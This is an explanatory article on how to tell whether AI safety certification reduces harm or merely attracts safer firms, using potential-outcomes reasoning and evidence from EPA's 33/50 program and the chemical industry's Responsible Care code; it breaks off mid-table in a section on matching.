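# Does AI safety certification reduce harm, or do safer firms join? How to tell the difference

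## Why safer members do not prove that certification works

Certification is a judgment by an outside body that a firm, product or process meets a stated standard. Factories hold certificates for pollution control and worker safety, hospitals for patient care, and online shops for honest dealing. AI companies are now being asked to do something similar. In September 2026, executives from six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for independent external auditors, although NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. Once AI schemes have members, somebody will compare them with non-members, probably find that the members cause less harm, and credit the scheme for the difference.

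Comparing members with non-members cannot show that certification works, because a firm that was careful before it joined will look careful afterwards even if the scheme changed nothing. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in older voluntary programs. Much of their effort goes into estimating how much harm members would have caused had they not joined, which nobody can observe.

### What a certificate consists of

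Certification has at least five parts: a written standard; preparation, when staff change their routines and fill gaps before the auditor comes; the outside audit; the public mark that the firm may then show customers; and the threat of losing that mark.

Each part can matter without the others. *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) makes this point about ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The standard requires a firm to set objectives, train staff, keep documents and audit itself, but it sets no limit on emissions. A firm can adopt all of these practices privately and never certify. Certification means publicly submitting to an independent audit, and earlier research had mostly not distinguished it from adopting the practices.

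The difference in harm between certified firms and uncertified firms that follow the same standard reflects the audit, the mark and the threat, plus whatever led some firms to certify and others not to. If the uncertified firms ignore the standard, the difference also includes the effect of preparation. If preparation accounts for all of the reduction in harm, a government could publish the standard, help firms follow it and save the auditors' fees.

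The audit may turn up faults that staff had missed, or the date in the calendar may simply concentrate minds. But an audit does not guarantee honesty, as King and colleagues note, and a firm can let its practices slide once the auditor has gone. The threat of losing the mark ought to prevent that, provided the certifier will actually withdraw one. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code originally had neither an effective outside inspection system nor a way to punish firms that ignored it, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

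Unlike the rest of certification, the mark affects safety through other people's behavior. In the theoretical model in *Voluntary Product Safety Certification*, certified products can have more accidents because their users take less care. A clinic that trusts a certified diagnostic model might check fewer of its answers.

### The gap between members and non-members

Statisticians handle the unobservable quantity with what they call potential outcomes. For one firm over one year, Y(1) is the harm it would cause with the certificate, and Y(0) is the harm it would cause without it. The treatment effect for that firm is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Both outcomes are defined before the firm decides whether to certify, but only one then occurs. The other is the counterfactual.

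No data set, however large, contains both numbers for the same firm in the same year. Imbens and Wooldridge (2008), in *Recent Developments in the Econometrics of Program Evaluation*, use the statistician Paul Holland's name for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". They also observe that the two outcomes are better defined when the manipulation is specified more precisely, which is why the five parts matter here. "Without certification" might mean without the audit, or without the standard as well, and these two counterfactuals can give different answers.

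Since the effect on a single firm is out of reach, researchers work with averages. Let D = 1 for firms that join and D = 0 for firms that stay out. Anyone can observe the joiners' average harm with the certificate and the other firms' average harm without it. Subtract and add the joiners' unseen average, E[Y(0) | D = 1], and the observed gap splits in two:

$$E[Y(1)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]$$
$$=\big(E[Y(1)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=1]\big)+\big(E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]\big)$$

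The observed gap equals the effect on joiners plus the selection effect. The effect on joiners is the average effect of certification on firms that chose to certify, which the literature calls the average treatment effect on the treated. The selection effect is the part of the gap that would exist even if certification did nothing. Because this equation is an identity, it holds in any data without assumptions, but it cannot separate the two effects without an estimate of the average outcome joiners would have had if they had not certified.

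Suppose certified firms have 4 incidents per million uses of their AI products and uncertified firms have 10, a gap of 6. Suppose also that the certified firms would have had 5 incidents per million if they had not joined. Then certification prevented 1 incident per million, and the remaining gap of 5 would have existed without it: 4 − 10 = (4 − 5) + (5 − 10).

The 5 is the number nobody would ever see. Change it and the story changes, while the data stay exactly as they were:

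| Invented case | Joiners, certified (seen) | Joiners, had they stayed out (unseen) | Non-joiners (seen) | Observed gap | Effect on joiners | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly selection | 4 | 5 | 10 | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| Certification does nothing | 4 | 4 | 10 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Mostly certification | 4 | 9 | 10 | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| Riskier firms join | 11 | 14 | 10 | +1 | −3 | +4 |

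The first three rows would all support the same public claim that members are safer. In the last row, members look slightly worse than non-members, even though certification has prevented 3 incidents per million among them.

That last pattern is easy to find outside business. The textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal* uses a 2005 American health survey in which people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 respondents who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for the 90,049 who had not. The hospital group reported worse health, probably because ill people go to hospital rather than because hospitals make people ill. A selection effect like this can be large enough to hide a real benefit completely.

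### Safe firms join, and so do risky ones

The usual suspicion is that safe firms are the ones that join, and there is a good argument for it. King and colleagues borrow it from Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, in which a diploma can distinguish productive workers even if college teaches them nothing. This works if the diploma costs good performers less than bad ones and the reward for holding it lies between the two costs. Suppose a safety certificate brings in $100,000 of extra business. Preparation and fees would cost a safe firm $60,000 and a risky firm $150,000, because the risky firm has much more to fix. Only the safe firms would certify, so the certificate would identify them perfectly even if certification had prevented no incidents.

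*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American manufacturing sites, found evidence of this kind of sorting. ISO 14001 attracted companies whose environmental performance was already better, and adopting the standard then improved it further.

But risky firms also have reasons to join. If the certifier does not check carefully, a seal is most valuable to a firm with something to hide, and some website trust seals attracted such firms. A firm with real problems may also join to get help with them or to keep regulators away. Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the American chemical makers' association used voluntary environmental action to discourage new rules that would have raised the industry's costs. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) points out that when an industry polices itself, the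 whole industry often bears the consequences of a failure, and the firm at fault bears only part of them. A careless member can therefore benefit from the other members' good reputation.

Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* recounts a debate about the energy conservation programs of the 1970s that gives some help in guessing which way self-selection biases the results. Analysts said that ignoring self-selection was bound to overstate the benefits, because the people who volunteer are the ones for whom the changes are cheapest. Another analyst, Keating, replied in 1989 that it could just as well understate them, because people join when they expect to gain the most, and without the program they might have done less than non-members. The direction depended on what the program offered. Where it paid subsidies, people who had already made the investment were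 not eligible, so understatement was the bigger worry. Where it offered no such inducement, people who had already invested could join at no extra cost and were the most likely to do so, which made overstatement the bigger worry.

Harrison thought the voluntary environmental programs of the time looked more like the second kind. An AI scheme that offers a logo and a press conference also looks like the second kind, but one that pays for small firms' audits might not.

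Many firms join for reasons that have little to do with their safety. Across 7,899 American manufacturing sites, King and colleagues found certification to ISO 14001 more likely where the main buyers were far away, and where seller and buyer had lasting ties. Ford, GM and Toyota had announced a preference for certified suppliers. Harrison warns that managers' answers may not be credible if they are asked why they joined and what they would have done otherwise, because a firm that joined to fend off regulation wants the regulator to believe that it would behave well anyway.

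### What buyers, firms and governments each need to know

People who ask "does certification work?" may have quite different questions in mind.

A buyer wants to know whether the mark identifies safer firms, so the whole observed gap matters, including any part due to selection. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers is better off with 4 incidents per million than with 10, whatever the reason for the difference. This information is valuable. King and colleagues recall George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will not pay extra for a good one, so the sellers of good cars withdraw. But a mark does not necessarily sort firms correctly. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) wrote that companies and buyers were turning to workplace-safety certificates even though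 it was "largely unknown" whether these conveyed better safety.

If a firm wants to know whether certifying would make it safer, and it resembles the firms that have already joined, the relevant number is the effect on joiners, which is 1 incident per million in the first row of the table. A safety manager who expects the certificate to remove 6 incidents per million has mistaken the gap between members and non-members for that effect. *AI Certification* (Schuett, 2021) describes two purposes of certification, which are to inform outsiders about AI systems and to give insiders a reason to improve them. A scheme can achieve either purpose without achieving the other.

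A government wants to know whether more certification would reduce total harm. Suppose there are 100 firms with a million uses each, 40 of them certified, and the incident rates are those in the first row. Total harm is 40 × 4 + 60 × 10 = 760 incidents. Without the scheme it would have been 40 × 5 + 60 × 10 = 800, so the scheme prevents 40 incidents, or 5 percent. An official who assumed that certification caused the whole gap of 6 incidents per firm would expect to prevent 360 more by certifying the other 60 firms. If certification prevents 1 incident per firm, certifying them would prevent 60.

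Total harm can also rise or fall without any firm changing its conduct. If customers shift 10 million uses from uncertified firms to certified ones and incident rates stay the same, there are 60 fewer incidents, a larger reduction than the scheme's direct effect. Selection makes it harder to estimate the effect on firms that join, but it can help a government with few inspectors. *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* examines Mexico's Clean Industry Program and finds that the pattern of compliance and certification across sectors fits a model in which selection into the program lets regulators target their effort better.

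A certification scheme can leave the public worse off if it takes the place of a law that would otherwise have passed. Harrison argues that the scheme should then be compared with what the law would have achieved. If the scheme prevents 40 incidents but the law would have prevented 200, the public suffers 160 more incidents than it would have under the law, even though every member can truthfully report an improvement.

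### Firms that are pushed in

Firms that chose certification may have done so because they stood to gain from it. If a government makes certification compulsory, or large customers insist on it, the effect on the remaining firms may be different. Multiplying the effect on the firms that chose to join by the number of firms outside may therefore give the wrong total.

*Potential Outcomes and Randomization* has a made-up example that shows how badly this can go. Ten patients have COVID, and a perfect doctor knows how long each would live with a ventilator and without one. She gives ventilators to the five who benefit, and they gain 4.4 years on average. The other five would have lost 3.2 years on average. A rule that put everyone on a ventilator, on the strength of the 4.4, would shorten half the patients' lives. (The raw comparison misleads in the opposite direction. The ventilated patients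 live 0.4 years less than the rest, because a selection effect of −4.8 years swamps the benefit.)

Managers can't perfectly predict how certification would affect their firms, but they know things about them that outsiders don't. Imbens and Wooldridge trace the idea to a 1951 model by Roy, in which workers know what they would earn in each occupation and pick the one that pays best. Firms, too, mostly choose what is profitable, and a profitable certificate doesn't always prevent incidents. Certification might therefore improve safety more at firms that haven't joined than at those that have. In the running example, the joiners started at 5 incidents per million and perhaps had little left to fix. The others have 10, and a compulsory certificate might prevent 4 of those if the standard addresses the actual causes.

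It might also remove none, because a firm that never wanted the certificate can write the documents, pass the audit and carry on as before. King and colleagues take this risk seriously and cite work by Westphal and Zajac on companies whose long-term incentive plans existed on paper but had little connection to what the companies did.

Making certification compulsory also changes what the certificate does. In Spence's model, firms benefit from a certificate because poor performers lack it, so it stops distinguishing firms once they all hold one. Firms then no longer gain the extra business that motivated some of their effort. They still face audits, and the threat of losing the certificate may become much stronger, since a firm without one might have to stop trading. An estimate from a voluntary scheme combines the effects of extra business, audits and the threat of losing the certificate,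 and a mandate would change their relative sizes. For a government considering a mandate, suppliers that certified only because Ford, GM or Toyota pressured them are a better guide than the enthusiasts who signed up first.

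## The 33/50 toxic-release pledge: using invitations to separate effect from choice

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to the chief executives of thousands of companies and asked them to release less of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, toluene, lead and mercury. The 33/50 program was named for its goals of cutting national releases by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, measured against 1988. Joining was voluntary. EPA wrote to the biggest polluters first and pressed them hardest, and economists have since used these differences in timing and pressure to try to separate the program's effect from companies' choice to join.

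The program was a pledge, not a certification. In its final record, EPA (1999) counted 1,294 participants among 10,167 eligible companies. This 13 percent produced more than 60 percent of the 1988 releases. Each participant set its own target, and some named no figure. In return, participants got a certificate of appreciation, some publicity from EPA and access to workshops on preventing pollution. Arora and Cason (1994) noted in the magazine *Resources* that companies were "free to renege", and EPA had no penalty for those that missed their targets. Of the 779 companies whose pledges EPA could measure against 1988, 186 missed their targets, and the combined releases of those 186 rose by 1 percent between 1990 and 1995.

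The program is worth studying because of its data. American factories above a certain size must report every year their releases of more than 300 chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. This applies whether or not they joined the program, so researchers don't have to rely on what participants chose to disclose. However, the factories report their own figures, and EPA's totals for the program leave out waste sent to recyclers. A company could therefore lower its total by sending a solvent to a recycling plant while using as much of it as before.

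### Cuts that came before the program

EPA reported that releases of the 17 chemicals fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, so the country reached the 50 percent goal a year early. But EPA sent the first letters in early 1991, and releases had already fallen to 1,265 million pounds by the end of 1990. That drop of 231 million pounds, 28 percent of the 824 million pound decline between 1988 and 1995, happened before any company could have joined.

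The 1991 decline is also hard to attribute to the program. By the end of that year, releases were 32 percent below the 1988 level, nearly meeting the 1992 goal, yet most companies had received their letters only in July. If the program caused none of that year's decline, the most it could have caused is the 34 percent decline over the next four years.

An early baseline can also influence who joins. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, point out that a company that had already made its cuts by 1990 could sign up and take credit for them. Some cuts would also have happened without the program. The United States banned production of 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a solvent that damages the ozone layer, from 1996 under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Releases of the solvent fell from 201 million pounds to under 25 million, a drop equal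 to about a fifth of the program's total reduction.

EPA's comparison with other chemicals was a better argument than the headline figure. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by 47 percent, or 40 percent without the two ozone-depleting ones, while releases of the other chemicals in the inventory fell by 25 percent. However, Congress had listed the targeted chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, and companies expected strict limits on them by 2000. Companies therefore had a reason to cut these chemicals first, whether or not they had signed the pledge.

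Participants also cut more than non-participants from 1988 to 1995 (64 percent versus 40 percent). The difference is less impressive when the period is split at 1990. The last column below, calculated from EPA's totals, shows what would have happened if each group had continued at its 1988–1990 pace.

| | 1988–1990, before the program | 1990–1995, during the program | 1990–1995, at the earlier pace |
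|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | −20.5% | −54.6% | −43.6% |
| Non-participants | −7.1% | −35.8% | −16.8% |

Participants beat their earlier pace by 11 percentage points, compared with 19 for non-participants. Two years of data are too few to establish a reliable trend, so this does not prove that the pledge backfired, but participants were already ahead before the program began. Arora and Cason suspected that non-participants also benefited from the program, because it brought safer substitutes onto the market. If so, the comparison group received part of the treatment, and the gap between the groups understates the program's effect.

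Whether participants were already cutting releases faster than other companies before the program depends on which companies are studied. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that among 325 manufacturers, future participants had cut their releases less than non-participants before the program, by 18.5 percent compared with 35.5 percent.

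### Comparing the invited with the uninvited

To avoid the selection effect in EPA's tables, researchers can first compare invited firms with uninvited ones, regardless of which firms joined. The invitation then serves as an instrument, meaning something that changes whether a firm joins and affects the firm's harm only through joining.

Suppose that 100 firms receive a letter inviting them to join and 100 similar firms do not. Forty of the invited firms join, as do 10 of the others. Over the next few years, the invited group cuts its releases by an average of 6 percentage points more than the uninvited group. If the letter affects releases only by getting more firms to join, the 30 extra joiners must account for the whole difference. An average of 6 points across 100 firms totals 600 points, or 20 points for each of the 30 extra joiners.

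Let Z = 1 for invited firms and 0 for the rest, let D = 1 for firms that join, and let C be a firm's percentage cut in releases. The formula divides the difference in outcome by the difference in joining:

$$\frac{E[C\mid Z=1]-E[C\mid Z=0]}{E[D\mid Z=1]-E[D\mid Z=0]}=\frac{6}{0.40-0.10}=20$$

The 20 points are the average effect on firms that joined because of the letter, assuming that no firm stayed out because it received one. The effect may have been larger or smaller for the 10 in each hundred that would have joined anyway.

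The real letters seem to have influenced many companies' decisions to join. EPA wrote to its "top 600" emitters in March 1991. After mergers and corrections, that list contained 509 companies, and 64 percent of them joined. Another 4,534 companies received letters in July, and 18 percent of them joined. The difference between those rates would make the formula's denominator 0.46, which is comfortably large.

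The first problem is in the numerator, because the two groups had very different emissions. The average company in the March group had released almost 2 million pounds of the chemicals in 1988, and the average company in the July group about 81,000. Big emitters had other reasons to cut their releases. For example, hundreds of newspaper articles singled out top polluters after the inventory became public in 1989 (Sam, Innes and Khanna, 2006, *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work?*).

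EPA consulted extensively with the March group, according to Arora and Cason. Every eligible company known to EPA in 1991 had an invitation by the summer, so the comparison is between an early letter with a lot of attention and a later one with little. A few calls from a regulator might get a leak fixed at a company that never signs. The formula would count that repair as an effect of joining, and would magnify it. In the invented example, dividing by 0.30 turns each such point into more than 3. If attention alone produced 1.5 of the 6 points, the true effect of joining would be 4.5 ÷ 0.30 = 15 points, not 20.

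### How a bad year can look like a good program

EPA chose the first group by past emissions, which creates a subtler problem. A plant's releases in any one year depend partly on luck, such as a large order or a spill. A list of the highest emitters will therefore include more than its share of plants that had a bad year. Most of those plants will have a more ordinary year next, and their releases will fall even if they change nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

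Even a small chance difference between invited and uninvited plants can distort the estimate. Suppose 200 identical plants each release 100 tons in a normal year. One year, by chance, half release 103 tons and half release 97, and the regulator invites the half at 103. The next year, both groups average 100 again. Releases have fallen 2.9 percent at the invited plants and risen 3.1 percent at the uninvited ones, a gap of 6 points. Dividing that gap by the 30-point difference in joining makes it look as if the program cut its members' releases by 20 percent, even though it had no effect.

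How much regression to the mean distorts the 33/50 results depends on the years a researcher uses. If EPA ranked companies on their 1988 figures, much of the chance excess in those figures would have disappeared by 1990, so a study that starts from 1990 or 1991 would avoid most of the distortion that affects one using the official 1988 baseline. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the participants' 20.5 percent cut before the program, since companies in the March group accounted for 87 percent of the participants' 1988 releases.

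McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, studied about 12,000 plants and used membership of the first group as their instrument. They defend this choice by noting that EPA picked companies by their total emissions and did not pick individual plants. They also control for the parent company's emissions in 1990. The defense is reasonable for a plant that is one of thirty in its company, because its own bad year would hardly move the company up the list, but it is weaker for a company with one dominant plant. Controlling for emissions is also of limited help because every one of the largest emitters was in the March group. With no similar companies in the July group, the statistical model has to extrapolate from much smaller ones.

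### Six studies that disagree

Two economists named Khanna have studied this program, Madhu Khanna with Damon and with Bi, and Neha Khanna with Vidovic. Their results mostly contradict each other.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry from 1989 to 1993. They first estimated how likely each company was to join, then used that probability, instead of the company's actual choice, to explain its releases. An early invitation was one predictor of joining. They concluded that participation had reduced releases, by a little under 19 percent according to Innes and Sam's account of the result.

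Gamper-Rabindran's *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (2006) excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals and analyzed each industry separately. As Sam and colleagues summarize her results, the program reduced releases in paper and fabricated metals, had no clear effect in four other industries, and increased releases in primary metals and in chemicals, the one industry where Khanna and Damon had found a benefit. She also raised the possibility that companies had lowered their measured releases by recycling more. McGuire and colleagues later found something similar. Participants were more likely than comparable plants to adopt nearly every method of dealing with the chemicals, but the strongest effect was on treating waste after producing it, the method EPA liked least.

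Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, covered more industries and the years 1991 to 1995. The estimated benefit disappeared once they controlled for time effects and for the cuts that companies had made before the program. A time effect is a separate term for each year that absorbs whatever happened to all companies in that year. A company's participation changes from 0 to 1 when it joins, in 1991 or later, and then stays at 1. Releases were falling everywhere during this period, so without time effects, some of that general fall is counted as an effect of participation.

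Innes and Sam also included time effects, but they found a larger benefit than any earlier study. They followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and credited the program with a cut equal to more than 45 percent of the participants' 1990 emissions. Between 70 and 85 percent of the effect came in 1992, and the additional effects in later years were too small to distinguish from zero.

A sudden drop in 1992 could mean that companies made the easy cuts as soon as they had promised to, or that they signed up because they already had cuts planned for that year. Innes and Sam tried to rule out the second explanation by estimating each company's unrecorded inclination to join and including it in the pollution model. The estimate comes partly from inspections and enforcement actions in 1989 and 1990. For it to work well, those events should affect later pollution only through joining or through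 the few other channels in the model. This is a strong assumption, because a company that got into trouble with the regulator in 1990 has a good reason to clean up by 1992 whether or not it joined.

Companies may have joined for lighter scrutiny as well as publicity. EPA had promised to treat participants and non-participants alike, but in the same paper Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 participation had reduced a plant's inspections by 26 to 37 percent, depending on the model, and its likelihood of facing an enforcement action by 44 percent.

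These researchers all treated a company as a single participant or assumed that all of its plants took part. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, used records of which plants had committed, and found that participating plants reduced their releases significantly faster. The effect shrank when they used company-level participation instead. Their 2008 draft, which covers 12,463 plants, estimated that releases fell about 35 percent a year faster using the plant-level records and about 6 percent a year faster using the company-level ones.

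Those two figures conflict less than they appear to. The participating companies in the draft owned more than 5,800 plants, but only 1,033 of them had made a commitment. If those 1,033 plants cut releases 35 percent faster and the rest did nothing extra, the average across all the plants would be about 6 percent faster.

The 35 percent figure is hard to believe. Compounded over four years, it implies that participating plants' releases ended up about 75 percent lower than they would have been otherwise. But *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna 2011) reports that the committed plants' total releases fell by 52 percent from 1991 to 1995, while those of the other plants in participating companies fell by 40 percent. If both results were right, the committed plants' releases would have nearly doubled without the program, while other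 plants' releases were falling. The two results need not match exactly, because totals reflect the largest plants and the regression counts every plant equally, but they should be closer than this.

Vidovic and Khanna's own test in that paper compares plants within participating companies. EPA recognized a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, so an individual plant gained nothing extra by committing. They wanted to know whether a pledge works without that reward. Their sample has 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies, and only 126 of the plants had committed. Releases fell by 46 percent at the committed plants and 43 percent at the rest. After adjusting for other influences, including each plant's releases in the previous year, they found that committing had no significant effect.

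The finding of "no significant effect" is consistent with a wide range of effects. In one version of the model in the supplement, *Sensitivity Analysis for, Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (2011), the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a cut of about 63 percent to more than a doubling. The comparison group also limits what the test can detect. If head office signed the pledge and then told every plant to cut, the committed plants and their sister plants would have improved together, and the difference between them would be zero even though the program had worked. The test measures only what a plant's own commitment adds to its parent company's, which is narrower than the effect of the program.

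### One variable behind much of the quarrel

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers handled the cuts that companies and plants made between 1988 and 1990. Khanna and Damon, Gamper-Rabindran, and Innes and Sam all used these earlier cuts to help predict who would join, but left them out of the model of later pollution. This assumes that earlier cuts affected later ones only through joining, which seems unlikely, because a plant that made its cheap improvements in 1989 has fewer of them left to make in 1992.

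In 2007, Vidovic and Khanna added the earlier cuts to the pollution model, and the program's effect disappeared. In their draft, Bi and Khanna tested the assumption that earlier cuts affect later pollution only through participation, and rejected it, although controlling for those cuts did not change their conclusion. Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 paper used a plant-level version of the same variable as an instrument, so its finding of no effect rests partly on the same assumption that weakens the positive findings.

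The invitations are also less useful for predicting participation in the plant-level studies. Being in the March group predicts well which companies joined, but Bi and Khanna found it too weak, on its own, to predict which plants did. They therefore combined the March and July groups and compared them with companies that EPA invited later. Many of those later companies had only recently started reporting the chemicals, which makes them an odd comparison for firms that had been reporting since 1988.

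The program probably sped up some cuts in releases, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how many. The very large estimates look wrong, and the finding of no effect is too imprecise to rule out a useful one. Releases fell faster for the targeted chemicals than for others, which is slight evidence that the program had an effect.

EPA's ranking would have allowed a fairer comparison than any of these. Companies just above and just below the cutoff for the March letters must have had similar emissions, publicity and luck, but one group got early letters and persistent follow-up while the other waited until July. Comparing firms on either side of such a cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design. None of the six studies does this, and neither do McGuire and colleagues.

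This comparison would be hard to make now. It requires the original ranking, and even the length of that list is uncertain. EPA called it the top 600, Arora and Cason counted 555 companies, and the final record has 509. The July letters came about four months after the March ones, so the comparison would mostly measure the effect of EPA's extra attention. It would also apply only to companies near the cutoff, which released far less than those at the top. EPA could have avoided most of these problems in 1991 by choosing at random which companies got the early letters.

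## Responsible Care: one chemical-industry code, different answers on pollution and accidents

The American chemical industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched its own code, Responsible Care, in October 1989, about a year and a half before EPA sent its first 33/50 letters. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public held it against the whole industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The best-known studies of the code's effects found opposite results for pollution and accidents.

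Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The section on pollution called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without naming an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

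Outsiders who tried to check on members got little help. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered all nine. The association added a peer review in 1996, but it was not an audit. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

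Companies could sign up for the code only by joining the association, which also provided lobbying, public relations and technical meetings. A comparison of members with non-members therefore includes the effects of those services as well as the code.

### Dirtier firms joined and improved more slowly

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the same public inventory of toxic releases as the 33/50 studies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. In 1990, members were more likely than non-members to exceed this benchmark. They were also larger and better known. Selection therefore made the program look worse than it was, whereas the usual concern is that selection makes a program look better.

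Once in, members improved more slowly than other firms between 1990 and 1996. To deal with permanent differences between companies, King and Lenox then added fixed effects, a separate constant for each firm. The gap was no longer statistically significant, which might suggest that selection explained it. But the firm-level estimate actually grew, from −0.045 to −0.070 on their standardized scale, while its standard error nearly tripled. Fixed effects discard every firm whose membership never changed, and membership only rose from 130 firms to 160 in those years, so there was little left to learn from. (At the level of individual plants the estimate did shrink, from −0.021 to −0.009.)

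Because the association imposed the code in 1989 on companies that already belonged to it, King and Lenox could also compare how fast members and non-members cut their total emissions before and after. With fixed effects, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 12 percentage points among non-members and about 1 point among members, a statistically significant difference. Either the code slowed members' reductions or something sped up those of non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

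### Borrowing traits from a firm's other plants

Companies decide whether to join Responsible Care, and their membership covers all their plants. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use this to build an instrument for membership. If, for example, local regulators pressed Dow Chemical to cut emissions at a New Jersey plant, joining would cost Dow less because it would have to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joined, its Louisiana plant would also become a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The traits of a plant's sister plants can therefore predict its membership, and the method assumes that they don't directly affect its pollution. The traits used were the sister plants' share of strictly regulated pollutants, how polluting their lines of business were, and the character of their neighborhoods.

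The published version of the study (2013) covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that members' toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9 percent higher than that of equivalent non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership would have offset roughly four years of that decline.

The instrument fails if events in New Jersey affect pollution at the Louisiana plant other than through membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that engineers who solve a problem at one plant may carry the solution to another. That would make the code look better than it was, so it can't explain why members came out dirtier. Two other possibilities could explain it. Dow might pay for the New Jersey cleanup out of the Louisiana plant's budget, or it might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, where nobody is complaining. Either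 would raise pollution at the Louisiana plant, and the researchers would attribute the increase to Responsible Care.

The researchers ran the standard check, which tests whether different instruments give similar answers, and found no problem. But instruments that share a flaw will also give similar answers. In the working paper's main model, most of the sister-plant traits barely predicted membership. The strong predictors were whether the firm had been a member the year before and whether it had belonged to the association before 1989, both of which the researchers also used as instruments. Last year's membership is a doubtful instrument because the same company chose it for much the same reasons as this year's.

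The working paper's estimates were also smaller than the published one. In its main estimate, based on 2,735 plants, members emitted 5 percent more pollution per employee than equivalent non-members, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 percent less to 12 percent more. Some versions that split the period into blocks of years gave 7 to 9 percent. The published estimate is 15.1 percent. Modeling choices may explain some of the gap, since a version of the working paper's analysis that did not control for each plant's pollution in the previous year gave 11 percent, which was still not statistically significant.

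A simple comparison of members and non-members, without instrumental variables, gave a pollution gap nearly five times the draft's main estimate. Most of that gap was therefore due to selection, which fits King and Lenox's finding that dirtier firms joined. The claim that the code made plants dirtier is weakly supported. It is much safer to conclude that the code did not make them noticeably cleaner, because none of these analyses found a statistically significant average reduction in pollution.

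### Accidents fell by a lot, or by a little

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, then studied safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and found 304 from 1988 to 2001 across 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms. Members again looked worse, with 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for other plants.

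The instrument this time was the share of a firm's toxic releases that the law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules would force companies to cut these chemicals whether or not they joined Responsible Care, so a firm with a high share gave up little by promising to cut them and could gain good publicity. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the share should not affect accidents directly, because pollution controls such as an incinerator on a chimney do not prevent falls from ladders or pressure building up in tanks.

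With this instrument, they estimated that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the program and 1.32 with it. This 69.3 percent reduction is significant only at the 10 percent level.

These numbers are hard to believe. Over the 7,929 plant-years of membership in the data, a reduction of 2.99 per 100 would mean that the program prevented about 237 serious accidents, but all the plants in the study had only 304 between them. The estimates are also inconsistent with each other. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran separately analyzed the 212 accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the code, and estimated that without the program members would have had 6.70 of these per 100 plants. The corresponding estimate for all accidents was only 4.31. The rate for all accidents can't be lower than the rate for some of them, so at least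 one of the estimates is badly off.

Matching on the same data gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 52 accidents over the whole period.

### How matching works, and what it cannot see

Matching compares each member with non-members that have similar recorded traits. For these plants, those traits included the number of employees, union status, pollution intensity, past safety inspections and fines, and the neighborhood. A non-member that equals a member on every trait is nearly impossible to find, so researchers combine the traits into one number, the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a plant with those traits belongs to a member firm. In 1983 the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed that members and non-members with the same score have the same mix of the traits used to calculate it.

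Suppose an industry has 100 large plants with a score of 0.8 and 100 small plants with a score of 0.2. Accident rates are per 100 plants per year.

| Invented example | Member plants | Members' accident rate | Non-member plants | Non-members' accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
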